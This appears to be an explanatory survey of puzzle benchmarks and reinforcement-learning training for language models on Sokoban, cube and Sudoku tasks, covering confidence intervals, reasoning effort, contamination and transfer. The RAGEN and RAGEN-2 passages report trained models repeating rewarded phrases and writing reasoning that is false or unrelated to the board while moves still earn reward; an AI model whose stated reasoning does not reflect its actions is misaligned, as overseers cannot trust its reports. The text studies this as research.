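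Testing a model on more puzzles gives a more reliable score than repeating the same ones. *SokoBench* collects 32 answers at each corridor length by using four levels with eight attempts at each. If a model solves half of 32 different levels, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 34% to 66%. But if it solves two of four levels every time and the other two never, the 32 answers are only as informative as four, and the interval widens to 15% to 85%.

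### Token limits, reasoning effort and changing models

A token limit can make a model fail a puzzle it would have solved with more tokens. Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit on problems with random names. If many answers end at the limit, rerunning those puzzles with a higher limit would show whether the model needed more tokens or was stuck in a loop.

Many providers also let the user choose how much a model reasons. *TuringSpace* (2026), which tests models on interactive CAPTCHAs (tasks that websites use to tell people from programs), ran four models on the same 125 tasks at every available effort setting. More effort helped only some of the models. Across ten models at medium effort, the stronger ones used more of their reasoning on the hard tasks but did not write more overall.

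Some of the extra reasoning doesn't improve accuracy. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) examined six open-weight models, which wrote an average of 8,281 tokens before answering. They continued well past the point where their accuracy peaked, and most of the later steps left it unchanged. Shojaee and colleagues saw something similar on small puzzles, where models often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones.

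Utsho and colleagues observe that longer reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy at high difficulty. But models tend to write more when a puzzle is hard for them, so this doesn't show that extra effort is useless. Testing the effect of effort requires running the same puzzles at different effort settings, as *TuringSpace* does. In the *PetriBench* results described earlier, higher effort more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the hard questions, so a score is incomplete without its effort setting.

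A score may not be reproducible later, even with the same settings. Monti and colleagues sent their prompts through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to companies that host the models, and always used the same host. They warn that a host can change its software or the version of a model, so they recorded the model identifiers and dates. Keeping the original replies also helps, since they may be impossible to generate again.

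### How much 45 levels can show

On the 45 Sokoban levels that Corrêa and colleagues generated, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 (33%) and the planning program Scorpion Maidu solved 22 (49%). Another 45 levels from the same generator would give somewhat different scores. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. One standard method, the Wilson interval, is

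(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share solved, n is the number of levels and z is 1.96. The interval is about 21% to 48% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 35% to 63% for Scorpion Maidu.

The overlap between the two intervals doesn't by itself show that the solvers are equally good. Comparing the two rates directly, as if they came from separate sets of levels, gives a difference of 16 percentage points, with an interval from about −5 to 36. By this method, the gap could easily be due to chance.

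However, both solvers attempted the same levels, and the comparison above ignores this. Some levels are hard for everyone and some are easy for everyone, and neither kind helps to show which solver is better. A paired comparison uses only the levels that exactly one of them solved. If the solvers were equally good, each would be expected to win about half of those. The exact McNemar test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. The published totals fit very different splits:

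| Solved by both | Only Scorpion Maidu | Only Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chance of a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 12 | 5 | 14% |
| 0 | 22 | 15 | 32% |

In the first row, Scorpion Maidu solved every level that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved and seven more, which would be good evidence that it is better at levels of this kind. In the last row, the two models solved no levels in common, so the same totals would be weak evidence that Scorpion Maidu is better. Only the results for each level can show which row is closest to the truth, so a benchmark should publish them along with the totals.

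The test also has to allow for the number of comparisons. Corrêa and colleagues used eight planning domains. If two solvers were equally good in all eight, independent tests with a 5% error rate would still have about a one in three chance of finding at least one false difference. More levels would also help. An unpaired test would need about 150 levels for each solver to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 33% and 49%.

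## What happens when models are trained on the puzzles

A program that generates puzzles and checks the answers can also be used to train a model by reinforcement learning, which needs no human-written solutions. The model attempts a puzzle, the checker gives the attempt a number called a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts that earn high rewards more likely.

Training on a puzzle changes what a later score means. In *RAGEN*, the large model Qwen2.5-72B solved 19.5% of one-box Sokoban levels without any special training. A model less than a hundredth of its size solved 20.7% after playing thousands of games on levels from the same generator. The scores are nearly equal, but only the large model's score measures performance on a task it had not practised in the experiment.

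Ordinary programs solve these puzzles better than language models do. *RLVE*, which offers 400 training environments, aims instead to teach models habits that carry over to other tasks, and gives sorting a list as an example. A sorting program is faster and more reliable than a language model, but a model that learns to sort step by step may also learn to break up a problem, check its work and go back after a mistake.

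### Learning Sokoban by trial and error

*RAGEN* trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 6x6 Sokoban boards with one box. Each round of training went as follows:

1. A generator made eight boards.
2. The model played each board 16 times, with up to five turns and ten moves per game. It picks its words partly at random, so the games differed.
3. A program added up the reward for each game: 10 for solving the level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.1 for every move. A reply in the wrong format cost another 0.1.
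4. The training algorithm made the text of the better games more likely and that of the worse games less likely.
5. The updated model played new games, for up to 200 rounds.

GRPO, one of the two algorithms that *RAGEN* compared, scores each game against the others from the same board:

A = (R − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

Here R is the game's total reward, and A determines how strongly the algorithm encourages or discourages the moves in that game. The four-move solution to the small board in the first section earns 10 + 1 − 0.4 = 10.6, while ten moves that never get the box to the target earn −1. If four of the 16 games earn 10.6 and the rest earn −1, A is about 1.73 for each solution and −0.58 for each failure. If all 16 games earn −1, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from them about how to solve the board.

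The other algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well a game is going. On Sokoban, the model improved at first and then got worse with both algorithms, but the decline started later with PPO than with GRPO. *RAGEN* calls this the Echo Trap, in which the model keeps repeating phrases that once earned a reward and stops trying anything else. Training only on the boards with the most varied results delayed the decline.

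The model's written reasoning also shrank, from an average of 307 tokens to 90 after 200 rounds. A version trained to answer without reasoning did about as well on ordinary boards (20.7% against 21.5%). One printed game suggests why. The model wrote that it had to "push the box on the left", although the box was directly above the player. Its next moves happened to take the player to the correct side of the box, and the model solved the level. The reward depended only on the moves, so training reinforced the false statement as well as the moves.

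### Reasoning that no longer depends on the board

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, April 2026) followed up on this problem. It describes a failure called template collapse, in which a model's reasoning looks varied but contains nothing specific to the puzzle it is solving. On one board the model might write "I should move towards the box and push it to the target", and on another "The box has to reach the goal, so I'll get beside it".

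Researchers often monitor the variety of a model's text with a measure called entropy. For a puzzle X and a reasoning text Z, the total variety has two parts:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z|X) is the variety among texts written for the same puzzle, which is the part the usual measures track. The mutual information, I(X;Z), measures how much the text reveals about which puzzle it was written for. In template collapse, H(Z|X) stays high while I(X;Z) falls, so the usual measures don't detect the collapse.

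*RAGEN-2* estimates the mutual information with a matching test. For a group of puzzles, a program calculates how probable the model would find each reasoning text given each puzzle in turn. A text counts as matched if the puzzle it was written for gives the highest probability. With 64 puzzles, text that fits every puzzle equally well would match 1.56% of the time. During training, the matching rate fell well before the success rate did, so it can serve as an early warning. Across training runs, a measure of this kind had a modest correlation of 0.39 with the success rate, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14.

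The proposed explanation starts with boards on which all 16 games earn the same reward. Such a board gives the model no information about good play, but training also includes terms that keep the model close to its original version and keep its wording varied. These terms act the same way on every board. When most boards give little information, these terms dominate training and make the model's reasoning more similar from one board to the next.

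The remedy is to rank the boards by how much their rewards vary and train only on those at the top. These are some of the highest Sokoban success rates reached during training:

| Model | All boards | Selected boards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.3% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.4% | 43.2% |

The size of the gain is uncertain. Another table in *RAGEN-2* gives 23.6% instead of 28.9% for what appears to be the same experiment with Qwen2.5-3B. The selection also made no difference with one of the four training algorithms. In a more direct test of whether varied rewards help, a model trained only on the quarter of boards with the most varied rewards reached 21.1%, compared with 11.0% for a model trained only on the quarter with the least varied rewards.

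The link to mutual information is less certain. When the researchers kept all the boards but used only the best and worst games from each, the success rate rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, but their measure of mutual information fell from 0.83 to 0.20. A model can therefore get better at Sokoban while its reasoning becomes less specific to the board.

### SCOUT: learning from a much smaller network

Copying a good player works better than trial and error. *RAGEN* also trained a model on 1,000 Sokoban games solved by a search program, and the model reached 74.6%, compared with 20.3% for reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues, whose suite includes all three puzzles, used a similar idea in their training method, SCOUT, but their expert player is a small neural network that learns each puzzle from scratch.

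The network, or scout, receives the position as numbers and returns a move, without any text. Wang and colleagues say it has about 10,000 parameters, but the Sokoban network in their printed code has over a million. Both are tiny compared with a language model, so the scout can play very quickly. Training it on cubes scrambled with three turns took about ten minutes on ordinary processors.

The trained scout then plays about 4,000 games of each puzzle, and a program turns them into text by filling in the language model's prompts. The program leaves the space for reasoning empty because the scout produces none. The language model learns to imitate these games, then plays the puzzle itself for 200 rounds of reinforcement learning, in which it has to write out its reasoning before each move.

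These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-3B:

| Stage | Cube, depth 3 | Sokoban, 2 boxes | 4x4 Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| After imitating the scout | 89% | 45% | 29% |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 90% | 55% | 97% |
| Best scout | 91% | 50% | 85% |

On the cube, nearly all of the gain came from imitation. The language model ended up about as good as the scout and often used its reasoning only to state the move it was about to make. On Sudoku, most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, and the model outperformed the scout. On both puzzles, the model also outperformed a scout stopped after a tenth of its training. That scout solved 34% of the cubes and 55% of the Sudokus, and the language model that learned from it went on to reach 60% and 98%.

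Wang and colleagues point out that their small model averages 0.86 over all six games in the suite, far above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.60. But Gemini played from the instructions alone. The comparison shows that practice requiring little compute can help more on a narrow task than using a much larger model, but it doesn't show that the small model is better at planning.

The cube result also shows how training puzzles can overlap with test puzzles. There are only 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 sequences of three quarter turns. If the 4,000 training games began with independent three-turn scrambles, they would have included about 90% of those sequences, and Wang and colleagues don't describe removing them from the test. We therefore can't tell from the 90% score whether the model learned a method or memorized the move for each position. Seeing the puzzles in training doesn't always lead to a high score, though.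 The Sudoku games would have covered practically all 288 complete 4x4 grids, yet the model reached only 29% after imitation training.

### Harder cubes and a series of games

Testing the model on deeper scrambles than it trained on should show whether it learned a method or memorized solutions. The model trained at depth 3 solved 58% of cubes at depth 4 and 45% at depth 5.

However, cancelling turns weaken this evidence, as they did for the model trained at depth 1. If the turns are independent, about 57% of five-turn scrambles are at most three quarter turns from solved. A model that solved 90% of those and none of the others would score 51%, more than the model's actual 45%. This estimate assumes that the model does equally well when the whole cube has been rotated. The depth-4 result is slightly better evidence, because only 46% of four-turn scrambles are within three turns of solved.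 But a random first move would put roughly a fifth of the others within three turns of solved, and the model had up to 25 moves.

Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on five games in a row and measured its Sudoku score after each. In the first game, the model chooses between two slot machines, and in the second, FrozenLake, it has to cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole.

| Latest game trained on | Sudoku, reinforcement learning only | Sudoku, SCOUT |
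|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 38% |
| Slot machines | 0% | 40% |
| FrozenLake | 0% | 43% |
| Sokoban | 0% | 48% |
| Cube | 2% | 52% |
| Sudoku | 34% | 98% |

With reinforcement learning alone, the model learned almost no Sudoku from training on four other games. After training on Sokoban, its score on one-turn cube scrambles fell from 23% to 17%. The earlier games may have made Sudoku easier to learn, because the same model reached only 6% when it trained on Sudoku alone. That comparison appears to use one run of each kind, and results vary a lot between such runs.

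With SCOUT, the model's Sudoku score rose from 38% to 52% before it began reinforcement learning on Sudoku. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on Sokoban and the cube helped it reason about Sudoku. But the model had already imitated Sudoku games, and a third of the rise came from training on the slot machines and FrozenLake, which have little in common with Sudoku. The imitated games didn't include written thoughts before each move, so practice at writing them could explain the rise just as well. The model also kept its skill at the earlier games as it learned the later ones, which models often fail to do.

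### Contamination and its limits

SCOUT's training games probably overlap with its cube test, which would be a form of contamination. Readers can estimate the overlap because Wang and colleagues describe the games. Companies seldom publish the training data of their largest models, so testers try to design puzzles that a model can't have seen.

Generating new puzzles is the simplest way to avoid testing a model on puzzles from its training data, and it works well for large Sokoban boards and 9x9 Sudokus. It fails when there are few possible puzzles, as with cubes scrambled by only a few moves. New puzzles also resemble the training puzzles if both come from the same generator. Sokoban boards, for example, will usually have the same size and number of boxes, and the same tricks will tend to work on them.

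A related approach is to test a model on puzzles published after its training ended. *Puzzling-Bench* sets aside 254 puzzles that are newer than the training data of six of its nine models. The other three may have been trained on them, and later models may be too, so this kind of test needs a constant supply of new puzzles.

Rotating the maps, as *SokoBench* does, guards against a model that has memorised a particular layout. But a square board has only eight rotated and mirrored versions, and a developer can easily add all of them to the training data. Rotation can also make the text harder to read, as with the vertical corridors, so a lower score on the rotated map doesn't prove that the model had memorised the original.

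Renaming the symbols tests whether a skill depends on the characters used in training. In one of *RAGEN*'s experiments, the trained model solved 33.6% of ordinary boards and 31.6% of boards with new symbols, so it had learned more than a link between particular characters and moves. It solved only 6.6% of 8x8 boards with two boxes. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the game even with random names, so new symbols don't disguise it.

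Unusual rules, like those in *Sudoku-Bench*, are harder to prepare for. If a Sokoban player had to pull boxes instead of pushing them, a model that relied on memorised advice about corners would often go wrong. But a low score could mean that the model misread the new rule rather than reasoned badly. Good variants also take people a long time to design, and once the puzzles and solutions are online, they can end up in training data too.

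### Collections of puzzles for training

Many developers now train on large mixtures of puzzles. Besides Reasoning Gym, they can use *SynLogic* (2025), which has 35 tasks, and Enigmata (2025), which has 36 families of puzzles in seven categories. *SAT-RL* (2026) lists 1,901 test items, including two groups of 60 Sudokus and several kinds of sliding puzzle, but no Sokoban or cube. Developers can also use these collections without reinforcement learning. *Reasoning Core* (2026) instead trains models to predict completed solutions.

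A faulty checker does more harm in training than in testing, because the model learns from the checker's mistakes. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) found that Enigmata's checkers for two puzzle families accepted only one stored solution when others were valid, so training with them would discourage correct answers. The researchers fixed these checkers and removed a crossword family that contained made-up filler letters. Their version has 161,213 training items and 998 test items, so its scores are not comparable with results on the original 1,901 test items. *AutoLogi* (2025), which uses language models to write both the puzzles and the checkers, still found errors in about 3% of the checking results.

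Enigmata's training and test puzzles come from the same families. A high score after training therefore shows that the model can solve new puzzles of a kind it was trained on, which is weaker evidence of general reasoning than success on a kind it wasn't trained on.

### Transfer to mathematics, code and planning

Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on one category of Reasoning Gym at a time and tested it on others. After training on games, it changed as follows:

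| Test category | Before | After training on games |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Cognition | 11.6% | 24.7% |
| Geometry | 0.8% | 6.8% |
| Graphs | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| ARC (abstract grid patterns) | 6.5% | 4.3% |

Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that skill at satisfying constraints transferred from games to algebra, where the model's score nearly doubled. But in a separate experiment, training on games raised the score on an unfamiliar game only from zero to 3.3%, so it seems unlikely that what the model learned about games explains the algebra gain. The model may instead have learned to put its answers in the required format, which would raise its score in any category where it could already find the answer. Training it for the same time with rewards for format alone would test this.

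In the same study, a model trained on algebra, arithmetic and geometry improved from 48.5% to 58.2% on the MATH problems. Its training was mathematical, so the gain is not evidence that training on puzzles helps. A second model, Llama 3.2 3B, gained only 1.1 points from the same kind of training.

*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) gives better support for a link between puzzles and mathematics. Training on logic puzzles often improved its models' mathematics but had inconsistent effects on their code. Performance on one outside test rose and then fell as training went on, which the study attributes to overfitting to the puzzles' fixed format. SCOUT raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, only from 64% to 65%. The model's average over nine general tests rose from 56% to 60%, but more than half of that gain came from two tests of factual knowledge. Puzzles can't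 teach facts, so the model had probably become better at giving short answers.

Results conflict on whether training improves planning on new kinds of tasks. *lmgame-Bench* reports that reinforcement learning on a single game improved results on other games and on planning tasks outside the benchmark. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters did well in the planning domains it had trained on but produced no valid plans for 500 problems from two new domains. It wrote correct PDDL and seldom broke the rules for individual actions, but it went in loops or wandered without getting closer to the goal. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), models also planned well on new problems that resembled their training data, but the best of them failed on problems that didn't, even though that model's internal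 activity still distinguished legal from illegal actions.

In both studies, the models kept some knowledge of which actions were allowed but could not use it to reach an unfamiliar goal. In Sokoban, a model with the same weakness would make legal pushes without solving the level. Most of the models in these transfer experiments are small, so the results are a poor guide to how much a leading model of late 2026 would gain from the same training.
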